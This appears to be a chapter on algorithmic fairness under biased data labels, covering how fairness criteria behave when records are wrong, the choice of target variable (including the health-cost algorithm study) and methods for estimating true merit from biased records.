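### Which criteria survive which errors?

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) examines whether a firm that enforces a fairness criterion on biased data also meets that criterion in reality. In the model, the firm sees one score per applicant, such as a credit score, and sets a threshold for each group. It gains from accepting qualified applicants and loses from accepting unqualified ones. It chooses the most profitable thresholds that meet the criterion according to the data.

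| Error in the data | Independence | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some qualified people in the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Some unqualified people in the advantaged group labelled qualified | Holds | Usually fails | Holds |
| Scores too low for qualified people in the disadvantaged group | Fails | Fails | Holds |

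Separation needs both rates to match, so any of these errors can break it. In the last row, the labels are correct but the inputs are wrong. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of a lender that judges job stability by days worked in the past three years, which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. Even independence fails here, because the firm sets its thresholds using an incorrect distribution of the group's scores.

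The result in the first row differs from the opening example because the wrong labels fall on different people. In that example, true positive rates were equal on the records, but the real rates were 100% and 75%. Liao and Naghizadeh assume that the errors fall at random among people with the same score, so no rule based on the score can single out the mislabeled people. The 300 people in B whom the records show as qualified are then a random three-quarters of the 400 who really are, so a rule accepts about the same share of the 300 as of the 400. In the opening example, the model could identify exactly which qualified people the managers had overlooked. Something similar could happen in practice if managers underrate people who return from parental leave and the application form shows gaps in employment.

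Measured false positive rates can be wrong even when the errors in the records are random. Suppose a predictor accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in both groups, which satisfies separation. The records list 700 people in B as unqualified, but 100 of them are qualified. The predictor accepts 120 of the 600 unqualified people and 80 of the 100 qualified ones, so its measured false positive rate in B is 200 out of 700, or 29%. In A it is 20%. Unqualified applicants therefore appear more likely to be accepted in B than in A, although the real rates are equal. If another predictor had a true positive rate of 80% and a measured false positive rate of 20% in both groups, it would pass the test, but its real false positive rate would be 20% in A and only 10% in B.

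Enforcing a fairness criterion also makes the error affect both groups. Without a criterion, underrating B raises only B's threshold. If the firm must keep acceptance rates or true positive rates equal, it raises both thresholds, because accepting people from B looks less profitable than it is and A's rate has to match B's. Liao and Naghizadeh see an advantage in this, since the firm loses business in both groups and has more reason to correct its data. But a firm that doesn't suspect an error won't know it is losing business.

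Researchers tested how biased records affect fairness criteria using US credit scores. They treated the recorded repayment rates as the truth, then lowered those of Black borrowers. When the lender enforced equal false positive rates on the altered data, the real gap between the groups grew from under 1 percentage point to about 4. With no fairness criterion, the lender would have stopped lending to Black borrowers entirely, even at fairly low levels of bias, but all the criteria prevented this. On two other datasets, a fairness constraint sometimes made models more accurate on correct labels, because it kept them from fitting the label errors too closely.

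Under the first kind of error, true positive rates stay equal only if the firm enforces equality. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that flipping even a small proportion of the disadvantaged group's labels can widen the gap in true positive rates. With a flip rate of 0.2, which the paper considers fairly weak bias, leaving the group out of the training data completely could be better for it.

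### Is independence safer when the records are unreliable?

Independence still holds under both kinds of label error in the table. This seems to support a common piece of advice. In a guide to choosing a criterion in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) recommend independence if nobody can reliably establish the ground truth, and advise against using criteria that rely on the true outcome in that case. For example, a biopsy can settle whether a tumour is malignant, but a new crime may go undiscovered.

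The advice can be followed without knowing the label errors, but it relies on an assumption about the groups' true base rates. Liao and Naghizadeh proved that a firm that sets out to equalize acceptance rates will do so despite the label errors, but they didn't prove that equal acceptance rates are fair. If fairness means treating qualified people alike, equal acceptance rates are the right target only when the groups' true base rates are equal.

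In the example, the records show 600 qualified people in A and 300 in B. If A's figure is correct, equal acceptance rates would be right if the managers had overlooked half of B's qualified people, so that the real number was 600. They overlooked a quarter. More generally, if A's base rate is p_A and B's recorded rate is r_B, independence corrects the numbers exactly only if the share of B's qualified people missing from the records is

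m = 1 − r_B / p_A.

The records give r_B, but nothing in them shows whether m has this value.

Suppose the employer enforces independence anyway and hires 500 people from each group. In A it hires 500 of the 600 qualified people. In B it hires the 300 whom the records show as qualified and, because it has no other information, picks 200 of the other 700 at random. About 29 of those 200 are qualified. The real true positive rates are now close, at 83% in A and 82% in B, but largely because the employer has rejected 100 qualified people in A. About 171 of the 1,000 hires are unqualified. If the employer had hired all 900 people recorded as qualified and filled the last 100 places at random from everyone else, about 91 would have been unqualified.

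The advice can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose 800 people in B are qualified and the managers again overlook a quarter of them. The records then show 600 qualified people in each group, and a model that copies the records accepts 60% of each. The model passes independence, separation and calibration, but the employer turns away 200 qualified people in B and none in A. An auditor who relied on independence because the records were doubtful would approve this model.

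Even when the true base rates are equal, independence determines only how many people the employer takes from each group, not which ones. If the managers' errors are random among people with the same inputs, every recorded chance in B is three-quarters of the real one. The order of the applicants within B doesn't change, so the employer can still pick the best 500. If the managers mainly underrate people with career gaps, those people drop down the order and others from B get their places. B as a whole still gets its full share, so a test of independence doesn't detect the injustice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* studies types of bias in isolation using synthetic data, where such differences are visible because the truth is known. An employer with real records rarely knows which type of bias they contain.

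Ruf and Detyniecki do tie independence to equal base rates elsewhere in their guide. They match independence with the worldview "we're all equal", and separation and sufficiency with "what you see is what you get". Someone who wants to reflect real differences but distrusts the records therefore gets conflicting advice. Independence is a reasonable choice for that person only if there is some evidence from outside the records that the base rates are close. Otherwise it is better to treat a gap in acceptance rates as a reason to investigate the records and perhaps correct them.

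### "Bias preserving" and "bias transforming" criteria

Wachter and colleagues call a fairness criterion *bias preserving* if a model that predicts its recorded labels with zero error always satisfies it, and *bias transforming* if such a model can fail it. Separation, equal opportunity and calibration are bias preserving, while independence is bias transforming. They count 13 of 20 criteria from a 2018 review as bias preserving, though two of those qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using a trait such as race or sex.

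Separation never rules out the perfect predictor, a model that reproduces the recorded labels exactly. Hardt and colleagues counted this as an advantage, while Wachter and colleagues count it as a flaw. A fairness criterion should accept such a model if the labels are true, but not if they record old prejudice.

Wachter and colleagues designed the classification for European law. They argue that EU non-discrimination law aims not only at *formal equality*, which means applying the same rules to everyone, but also at *substantive equality*, which means changing conditions that hold some groups back. Someone who shows that a practice puts their group at a particular disadvantage can shift the burden of proof to the employer, who must then show that the practice serves a legitimate aim and that no less harmful means would achieve it. Wachter and colleagues think that a bias preserving criterion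 makes the claimant's task easier wherever past decisions were unequal, because an accurate model that satisfies it will often repeat those decisions. They accept either type of criterion for diagnosing problems, but recommend the bias transforming type for decisions about people in areas with a history of injustice.

"Bias" here covers both inaccurate records and real inequalities. If the managers had correctly recorded B's 400 qualified people, a model that selected 600 and 400 would still "preserve bias" in this sense. Wachter and colleagues intend this, since they want decision-makers to justify real inequalities too. But the two problems need different remedies. An employer who has overlooked 100 capable people can benefit by hiring them, while one who faces the effects of bad schools has to decide who should pay to correct those effects.

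The word "preserving" is also too strong, since an imperfect model that satisfies separation on the records predicts a smaller gap between groups than the records show. The definition does establish that a model that copies the labels satisfies these criteria.

The other category, "bias transforming", is vaguer. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (2024) finds the division useful but says it isn't clear what the term means technically. *Privilege Scores* (2025) adopts the division and asks for a more explicit account of what such methods measure and correct. Wachter and colleagues say the category is more mixed because it is defined negatively. It includes *conditional* independence, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups among people who share the same value of a chosen variable, such as salary. If that variable is the manager's rating, and the rating is also the label,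 conditional independence is the same as separation. The protection therefore depends on choosing a good variable, and Wachter and colleagues admit that developers may choose one that suits them. They want developers to publish the choice so that others can challenge it.

Wachter and colleagues also accept that equalizing loan approvals can bankrupt the people it is meant to help, which is a serious objection to preferring bias transforming criteria in general. They argue more convincingly that nobody should use a criterion that depends on the labels before deciding whether the labels can be trusted.

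### Criteria as evidence

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher argues that no statistical criterion defines fairness. None is necessary, because fair systems can violate each of them. Suppose a city gives every house the highest risk score for lead paint, because removing the paint is cheap and missing it could poison a child. If Black homeowners' houses contain lead more often, the same score corresponds to different rates of lead in the two groups. Calibration then fails, but nobody has grounds for complaint. No criterion is sufficient either. A bank that scores applicants purely by postcode, in order to avoid lending to Black people, can have calibrated scores if Black and other applicants within each postcode default at similar rates.

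Fleisher instead treats the criteria as evidence about whether a system is fair, just as a suspect's fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of murder. A murderer may have worn gloves, and a stolen knife may carry its innocent owner's fingerprints, but fingerprints are still evidence. An auditor should work out what results a fair system would produce in the circumstances and compare them with the actual results. What counts as evidence, and how strong it is, therefore depends on what the auditor already knows.

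On this view, label bias can weaken a test result, make it uninformative or reverse its meaning. An auditor who suspects that the managers' records are biased but doesn't know how should give little weight to a pass on separation, since a model that copied the bias would pass too. If the auditor knows that the managers overlooked a quarter of B's qualified people, at random among applicants with the same inputs, equal true positive rates on the records are still good evidence. But a fair predictor that accepts 80% of truly qualified and 20% of truly unqualified people in both groups should have recorded false positive rates of about 20% in A and 29% in B. Equal recorded false positive rates would therefore be a sign that the predictor is too strict with B.

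Biased arrest data can also change what the COMPAS evidence shows. Fleisher thinks the unequal false positive rates outweigh the calibrated scores, because false positives concern who goes to jail unnecessarily. If the police caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, there is a further reason to agree. Similar rearrest rates among people with the same score would then be a sign that the scores overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'.

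Fleisher also warns against *news management*, which means changing the evidence without changing what it is evidence of. For example, giving all white defendants higher COMPAS scores could equalize the false positive rates without helping any Black defendants. When the records are biased, trying to pass a fairness test can do direct harm. If an employer sees false positive rates of 20% and 29% and raises the threshold for B until they match, the employer will reject more of the qualified people whom the managers had already underrated.

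## How should the target variable be chosen?

When the recorded outcomes are biased, a decision-maker can sometimes avoid the problem by training the model to predict something else. In the best-documented case, changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those a model ranked as most in need of extra care.

### Cost as a proxy for health need

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

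The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its target was each patient's total medical cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes and anaemia. Yet the scores were close to calibrated for cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care the next year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

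Both findings can be true because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, they spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poverty can still make it hard to get to a doctor, and that distrust and discrimination may also reduce the care Black patients receive. The hospital's cost data were accurate, unlike the managers' records in the earlier example. The algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because it correctly predicted that less would be spent on them.

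Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used illnesses from the year the algorithm was trying to predict, which no real model could know in advance. A better guide to what a new target can achieve is their experiment with three new models, which differed only in their targets. Avoidable costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

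| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The larger share of Black patients is an improvement here only because the model trained on chronic conditions finds sicker people. The best target depends on the programme's purpose. Care management mostly works by preventing medical emergencies and doesn't lower costs overall, so avoidable cost is a reasonable choice. A hospital that cares about illness whether or not it leads to an emergency would choose chronic conditions.

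Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but they did little to correct the algorithm. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues then offered free help to remove bias from other health algorithms, according to *Research Insights*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. In 2020 Milliman, a firm that makes risk scores, tested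 its own models using the study's definition of bias. Other researchers have since reused the health data to study which inputs a model should have.

### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Experts' judgements can also be a poor target. Patients from underserved groups report more pain from knee osteoarthritis than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The grading system dates from 1957. According to Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, some people wondered whether the extra pain came from outside the knee, such as from stress.

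A team from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley trained a model to predict from a patient's X-ray how much pain the patient reported. They tested it on 1,295 patients held out of the training data. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education. When the team trained the model without patients from these groups, it explained less of the gaps.

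This suggests that much of the extra pain comes from knee damage that the standard grades don't capture. Doctors use severity to decide who gets treatment such as a knee replacement, so a better measure could change who is treated. A model trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have failed to detect the same damage.

A group's habit of reporting more pain improves the model's predictions only if it goes along with something visible on the X-ray. This limits the concern that reported pain is too subjective to be a good target because groups may describe the same pain differently. The other 57% of the racial gap is still unexplained and may come from outside the knee or from damage that the model didn't detect.

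### What each hiring target rewards

Most people agree that a care programme should help sick patients. They disagree more about what makes a good employee, so an employer's choice of target is partly a moral one. Four common options favour different people:

| Target | What it rewards | Whom it can disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions | Resembling the people recruiters chose before | Groups that recruiters passed over |
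| Managers' ratings | Good work and getting on with the manager | People whom managers underrate |
| Staying for two years | Loyalty, or a lack of better offers | People who leave to care for relatives or because colleagues treat them badly |
| Sales figures | Revenue, including luck with customers | People with poor sales territories or prejudiced customers |

Better measurement would solve some of these problems. A firm could replace a prejudiced manager's ratings with a blind check of each bookkeeper's accounts. But suppose a saleswoman sells 20% less than her colleagues because some customers won't deal with women. Her sales figures are already accurate, so better measurement wouldn't help. Whether the firm may hold her lower sales against similar applicants is a moral question. Similarly, if women leave a firm because colleagues harass them, a model trained on retention will penalize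 female applicants for the firm's own failings.

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe three ways a target can disadvantage a group. The quality it is meant to capture may be less common in the group, the employer may measure that quality less accurately for the group, or the available inputs may predict it less well. An employer can have a good reason to want an unevenly distributed quality, but it should still ask whether another target would serve its business equally well with a smaller gap between groups.

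Some targets are objectionable even if the model predicts them perfectly. Passi and Barocas give the example of US universities that predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. Instead of giving one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, a university can offer $5,000 each to four richer students who will pay the rest of the fees. Over four years, this brings in an extra $240,000. More accurate predictions would make this practice more effective.

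In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that there is no general tradeoff between fairness and accuracy, because accuracy is always relative to the chosen target. This is right about biased targets such as the managers' records. But a conflict can remain when the target is correct, because equal hiring rates force mistakes if the groups' true base rates differ. Cofone also argues that separation can't conflict with accuracy because separation is defined by error rates, but Hardt and colleagues' coin tosses achieve separation by making predictions less accurate.

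### How practitioners settle on a target

In practice, the choice of target variable often depends on what data a team happens to have. Passi and Barocas report on six months of fieldwork at a large US e-commerce company. One of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, collected details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Managers asked the data scientists to improve the quality of the leads.

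The team first defined a good lead for a dealer as a person that dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which affect those decisions. It had scores for only about a tenth of the leads and hoped to predict the rest. People with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team chose as its final target whether a person's score was above 500. The best models did only slightly better than chance at telling people just above 500 from people just below it, and the company halted the project.

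By then, the target was several steps away from the original goal. A person with a credit score of 490 and a steady new job might have suited some dealer, but would have counted as a bad lead. Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely discuss the ethics of such choices explicitly.

For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare. The interviewees wanted a target to be valid, meaning that it measures what they care about, but also simple, cheap, easy to predict and usable in other places. Several were strict about predictive performance but flexible about validity. One used an AUC of 0.7 as the threshold for continuing a project. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that interviewees treated validity less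 strictly because no single number captures it.

Another interviewee wanted to predict the complications of diabetes. Heart disease was hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the model's inputs. The project was only meant to demonstrate a new method. In a clinic, the switch would have left patients at risk of heart disease without a warning, even though the model's performance had improved.

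Some were more careful. One worked with a vet through 20 to 30 versions of a definition of an animal disease, checking the clinical notes for animals that each version misclassified. Another dropped a model for coeliac disease after realizing that the test results came only from patients who already looked ill to their doctors, while the clinic wanted to screen everyone.

Even careful people may find several targets defensible, and the choice among them determines who is selected. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) examines this choice when resources are limited. Suppose a firm has 100 posts and trains one model on ratings and another on retention. Both models select the same 60 applicants, but each fills the remaining 40 posts with different people. If both targets serve the firm equally well, it has no business reason to prefer the one with the larger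 gap between groups. It could also hire the 60 and look more closely at the 80 applicants whom only one model selected.

### Questions for an auditor

An auditor can test a target in the way that social scientists test a questionnaire or an exam. Four kinds of validity are especially useful, and each comes with a question:

- **Content validity:** Does the target cover every important part of the goal? One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees wanted to detect students who clicked through hints without trying. Hardworking students use hints too, so the interviewee also looked at response times and correct answers.
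- **Convergent validity:** Does the target agree with other measures of the same thing, and equally well in every group? Medical cost rises with illness among both Black and white patients, but at the same level of illness it is lower for Black patients.
- **Discriminant validity:** Does the target pick up something it shouldn't? The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect benefit fraud, but its target was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which includes honest mistakes.
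- **Predictive validity:** Does the target predict related outcomes, as *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) puts the question? An accounting firm could check whether highly rated bookkeepers go on to make fewer errors.

An auditor's answers are only as reliable as the measures the auditor compares the target with. For example, if two managers share a prejudice, their ratings will agree even though both are biased.

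Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) show in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* how a second measure can reveal differences in the true outcome between groups. Suppose the true outcome affects this measure in the same way in every group. If the measure then differs between groups among people with the same score, the true outcome must differ too. For the hospital algorithm, the number of chronic illnesses could serve as the second measure.

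Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the second measure may be too crude to detect one. Suppose it records only whether a patient has any chronic illness. If everyone with a certain score has at least one, groups averaging 4.8 and 3.8 illnesses will look identical. The illness count may also be biased. If Black patients see doctors less often, they may have more undiagnosed illnesses, and the real gap in health would be larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

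### A statistical test of discriminant validity

A model may turn out to predict a trait such as race better than the outcomes its developers care about. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test for this. In the main example, a law school uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether an applicant's first-year grades will be above the median. The legitimate outcomes are first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, and the score shouldn't predict race or gender better than these. For race, the test works as follows:

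1. Take students whose three outcomes and race are known, and calculate the model's score for each.
2. Use a separate set of students to convert the score into a probability for each of the four variables. A score of 0.7 might mean a 60% chance of good first-year grades and a 95% chance of being white.
3. For each student, calculate the error of each probability as −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what turned out to be true. If the student is white and gets good grades, the errors are 0.05 for race and 0.51 for grades.
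4. Rank each student's four errors from 1 (smallest) to 4 (largest), and average the ranks for race over all students. If the four variables were interchangeable, the average would be about 2.5.
5. Randomly shuffle the four errors within each student many times. If the average rank for race is almost never as high after shuffling as it really was, conclude that the score predicts the legitimate outcomes better than race.

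Any other result is inconclusive, because the score may predict race too well or there may be too few students to tell. With a single legitimate outcome, the test compares two errors per student instead of ranking four. If an auditor tests several models or traits, each result must meet a stricter threshold.

The law school model passed for gender but not for race. Gender had the largest of the four errors for 45.7% of students and the smallest for 2.4%, while race had the smallest for 91%. Coston also tried a model trained to hide race from a second model that tries to guess it, but this one didn't pass for race either.

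Differences in base rates still distort the comparison somewhat, even though the scores are converted to probabilities to prevent this. About 93% of the students in the data are white. Suppose a model gave everyone the same score, which would reveal nothing about race or grades. After conversion, every student would have a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. The average error would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so the score would seem to predict race better.

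The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose half the students are women and 95% of students pass the bar exam, which is the only legitimate outcome. If a score does not help predict who passes but identifies gender correctly 80% of the time, the average errors are 0.20 for the exam and 0.50 for gender. The score would pass the test even though it predicts only gender.

The worry about the original law school model is still justified, because its scores predict race (AUC 0.89) better than first-year grades (0.63) or the bar exam (0.76), and AUC doesn't depend on base rates. The evidence against the model trained to hide race is weaker. Its scores correlate less with race (0.10) than with any of the legitimate outcomes (0.14 to 0.21), so it may have failed because of the base rates alone.

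Coston also applied the test to COMPAS, with rearrest as the legitimate outcome. The scores didn't pass the test for age (being under 25), and they narrowly missed the threshold for race. The AUCs are 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black, so the scores predict whether a defendant is under 25 about as well as they predict rearrest. Coston acknowledges that even a clear pass wouldn't have shown that rearrest is a good proxy for reoffending.

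Comparing each error with the error from using the base rate alone would make the test more reliable. If a score still predicts race better than success, the target isn't necessarily the cause, because the inputs may contain more information about race than about success. Coston recommends reconsidering the choice of target and asking whether the task is suitable for prediction at all, instead of adjusting the model until it passes the test.

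### Risk or benefit?

An accounting firm needs to know how well each applicant would do if hired. A hospital that offers extra care needs to know how each patient would do with the care and how the same patient would do without it. The benefit to a patient with inputs x is

benefit(x) = P(bad outcome without help | x) − P(bad outcome with help | x).

A risk model usually estimates only the first term. Health systems that use one assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out. But suppose a programme has 100 places, and there are 100 patients at each of three levels of illness:

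| | Hospital admissions without the programme | Admissions with the programme | Admissions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Moderately ill | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Mildly ill | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Using a perfectly accurate risk model to assign the places would give them to the severely ill and prevent 5 admissions, while giving them to the moderately ill would prevent 30. No test of the model's accuracy would reveal that other patients would benefit more from the places.

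Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers pay too much attention to accuracy and too little to whether anyone is better off. Wisconsin uses a system that warns schools which students may drop out, but an observational study suggested that it did little or nothing for students' success. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme guided by data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The two cases don't isolate the effect of the target, since the students also received different help. In another trial, researchers gave some caseworkers a tool that recommended an employment programme for each jobseeker based on its estimated benefit, but the caseworkers largely ignored the tool.

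Benefit is harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. The most reliable way to estimate it is to assign some places at random. If the hospital offers the programme to a random 50 of the moderately ill patients, it should see about 10 admissions among them and 25 among the other 50. Ordinary records are less reliable, because the reasons doctors chose certain patients for the programme may also have affected those patients' outcomes.

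Choosing benefit over risk is also a moral decision. Some people would give the severely ill priority because they are worse off, even if the programme then prevented fewer admissions. Others would say there is little point in giving a place to someone the programme can't help.

A benefit model can also disadvantage the poor. Suppose that patients without a car miss many appointments, so the programme would prevent only 10 admissions among 100 of them who are moderately ill. The model would rank these patients below equally ill patients who have a car. If the hospital paid for taxis and these patients then came to every appointment, the programme might prevent 30 admissions among them too.

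## Can true merit be estimated from biased records?

Choosing another target helps only if the data contain a better one. If the managers' ratings are the only record of who can do the job, the employer has to estimate true ability from those ratings.

Different numbers of truly qualified people can produce the same records. In the earlier example, the managers' records show 300 qualified people among group B's 1,000 applicants. The records would look like this if 400 were qualified and the managers missed a quarter of them, if 600 were qualified and they missed half, or if 300 were qualified and they missed nobody. To choose among these possibilities, the employer needs a fact or an assumption from outside the records.

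Adriaensen and colleagues suggest setting the error rates from knowledge of the field, or estimating them from a small sample that has both biased and correct labels. For example, the employer could give a careful test to 70 of the 700 people in B whom the managers marked as unqualified. If ten passed, the best estimate would be that the managers had missed 100 qualified people in all, but with so small a sample the real number could plausibly be between about 50 and 160.

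Once the employer knows the error rates, the correction is simple, provided that the errors are random among people with the same inputs. If the managers miss a share m of the qualified and wrongly pass a share f of the unqualified, then

true chance = (recorded chance − f) / (1 − m − f).

With m = 25% and f = 0, a recorded chance of 45% becomes 60%.

Such a check is often impossible, because it is too late to find out whether someone rejected ten years ago could have done the job. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* calls correction in these circumstances "a crucial unmet need". Several methods rely on an assumption instead.

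### Fairness constraints as a correction

A fairness constraint usually makes a model less accurate on its training data. Blum and Stangl (2019) pointed out in *Recovering from Biased Data* that if those data are biased, the constraint can make the model more accurate in reality.

Suppose 3,000 people apply from group A and 1,000 from group B. Half of each group have strong applications, and 80% of these people are qualified. The other half have weak applications, and 20% of them are qualified. The managers record everyone in A correctly, but mark a random half of B's qualified people as unqualified. According to the records, only 40% of B's strong applicants are qualified, so a model that maximizes accuracy on the records rejects everyone in B.

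Now suppose the model must satisfy equal opportunity on the records. It can still reject all of B, but only if it also rejects all of A, where the records are good and the mistakes would be costly:

| Rule | Equal true positive rates on the records? | Mistakes according to the records | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A's strong applicants and nobody from B | No | 850 | 1,100 |
| Accept strong applicants from both groups | Yes | 950 | 800 |
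| Accept nobody | Yes | 1,750 | 2,000 |

The constraint leads the model to accept strong applicants from both groups, which is the best rule in reality. This rule passes the test because, as before, random errors don't change the true positive rates, which are 80% in both groups.

Blum and Stangl prove that this works whenever B is small enough and the errors are not too severe. Let r be B's share of the data, η the error rate of the best predictor, and ν the share of B's qualified people whom the managers mislabel. If mislabelling is the only problem, their condition simplifies to

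(1 − 2η) − 2rν(1 − η) > 0.

In the example, the left side of the condition is 0.4. If B makes up at most a third of the data and the best predictor is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the condition holds for any rate of mislabelling below 100%. Equal opportunity can also recover the best predictor when some of B's qualified people are missing from the data.

Separation doesn't work here because it excludes the best rule, which has a false positive rate of 20% in A and 40% in B according to the records. Blum and Stangl also reject independence, using a counterexample in which half of B's qualified people are missing, so the best predictor accepts half of A but only a third of the people left in B. Their verdict is too harsh when mislabelling is the only problem. In the example above, the best rule accepts 50% of each group, and independence would lead to it just as equal opportunity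 does. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, later worked out conditions under which independence succeeds.

The proof assumes that the groups' true base rates are equal, that the best predictor is equally accurate for both groups, and that the records are biased against only one of them. The employer with 1,000 places doesn't meet the first condition. Sharma and Deshpande extended the result to other kinds of data and error, but even their most general version requires the most accurate predictor to satisfy the fairness constraint on the true data. Anyone who uses a constraint to correct for biased records is therefore assuming that a model trained on correct records would have satisfied it, and can't confirm this from the biased records.

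### Reweighting the examples

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, adjust how much weight each example gets in training but leave every label as it is. They worry that changing the labels could legally count as training on falsified data.

They assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness criterion of the user's choice, such as independence. They also assume that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as their degree of bias allows, as if the people who assigned them had tried to be accurate but were prejudiced. If the criterion is independence and the groups don't overlap, the bias then multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor. Suppose the factor for group B is one third. An applicant with a 67% chance of being qualified has odds of 2 to 1, which the bias reduces to 2 to 3, or 40%. Counting B's positive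 examples three times as heavily as its negative ones restores the 67%.

Since nobody knows the factor, the method finds it by trial and error. It trains a model, raises the weight of positive examples in any group that the model accepts too rarely, and trains again until the acceptance rates match.

Jiang and Nachum tested reweighting on pictures of handwritten digits. They picked a random 20% of the training pictures and changed their labels to "2". A model trained on the altered labels identified 88.2% of new digits correctly, compared with 97.9% for one trained on the true labels. Reweighting raised accuracy to 96.2%. But they had given the method the correct share of 2s, 10%, and an employer doesn't know the corresponding share of qualified applicants.

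Using the method to equalize predictions on the COMPAS data raised the error rate from 31.5% to 35.4%. On real data, errors can be measured only against the recorded labels, so the increase could mean either that the method removed bias or that it made the predictions worse.

The form of the bias matters too. If managers overlook a random quarter of B's qualified people, someone certain to be qualified has only a 75% chance of being recorded as qualified. Multiplying the odds by a constant can't have this effect, because it leaves a probability of 100% unchanged. So the managers in the earlier example don't fit Jiang and Nachum's assumption.

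Blum and Stangl describe a case in which a simpler kind of reweighting fails because two errors cancel out in the recorded rate. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, including 300 of the 1,200 people in B. The managers mislabel half of the 300, and two-thirds of the 900 unqualified people are missing from the data. The records then contain 600 people from B, 150 of them labeled qualified. That is 25%, the same as in A, so reweighting based on the groups' rates corrects nothing. Equal opportunity still recovers the best predictor in this case.

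An earlier method, from *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels* (Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto, 2018), treats the unbiased label as a hidden variable. It requires the user to supply the true share of positives, because this can't be inferred from the data. One option the paper suggests is to use the average of the groups' recorded rates for both groups. For the employer with 1,000 places, that would be 45%, while the true rates are 60% and 40%.

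### How to estimate the desert decision

Zhang and colleagues treat the decision a person deserves as a hidden variable. They use a characteristic that helps predict who deserves the favourable decision but has no effect on discrimination, rather than asking the user to supply the variable's true rate.

Suppose an employer's records show which applicants it accepted, and someone has graded each application as high or low quality. Group A is advantaged and group B disadvantaged. Zhang and colleagues make three assumptions, which can be called:

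- **Same desert:** Among people with the same relevant qualifications, the share who deserve to be accepted is the same in both groups.
- **One-way errors:** The employer may reject deserving people from B or accept undeserving people from A, but never the reverse.
- **Neutral quality:** Quality helps to predict who deserves acceptance. But among equally deserving members of a group whose other qualifications are the same, it doesn't affect the chance of an undeserved decision.

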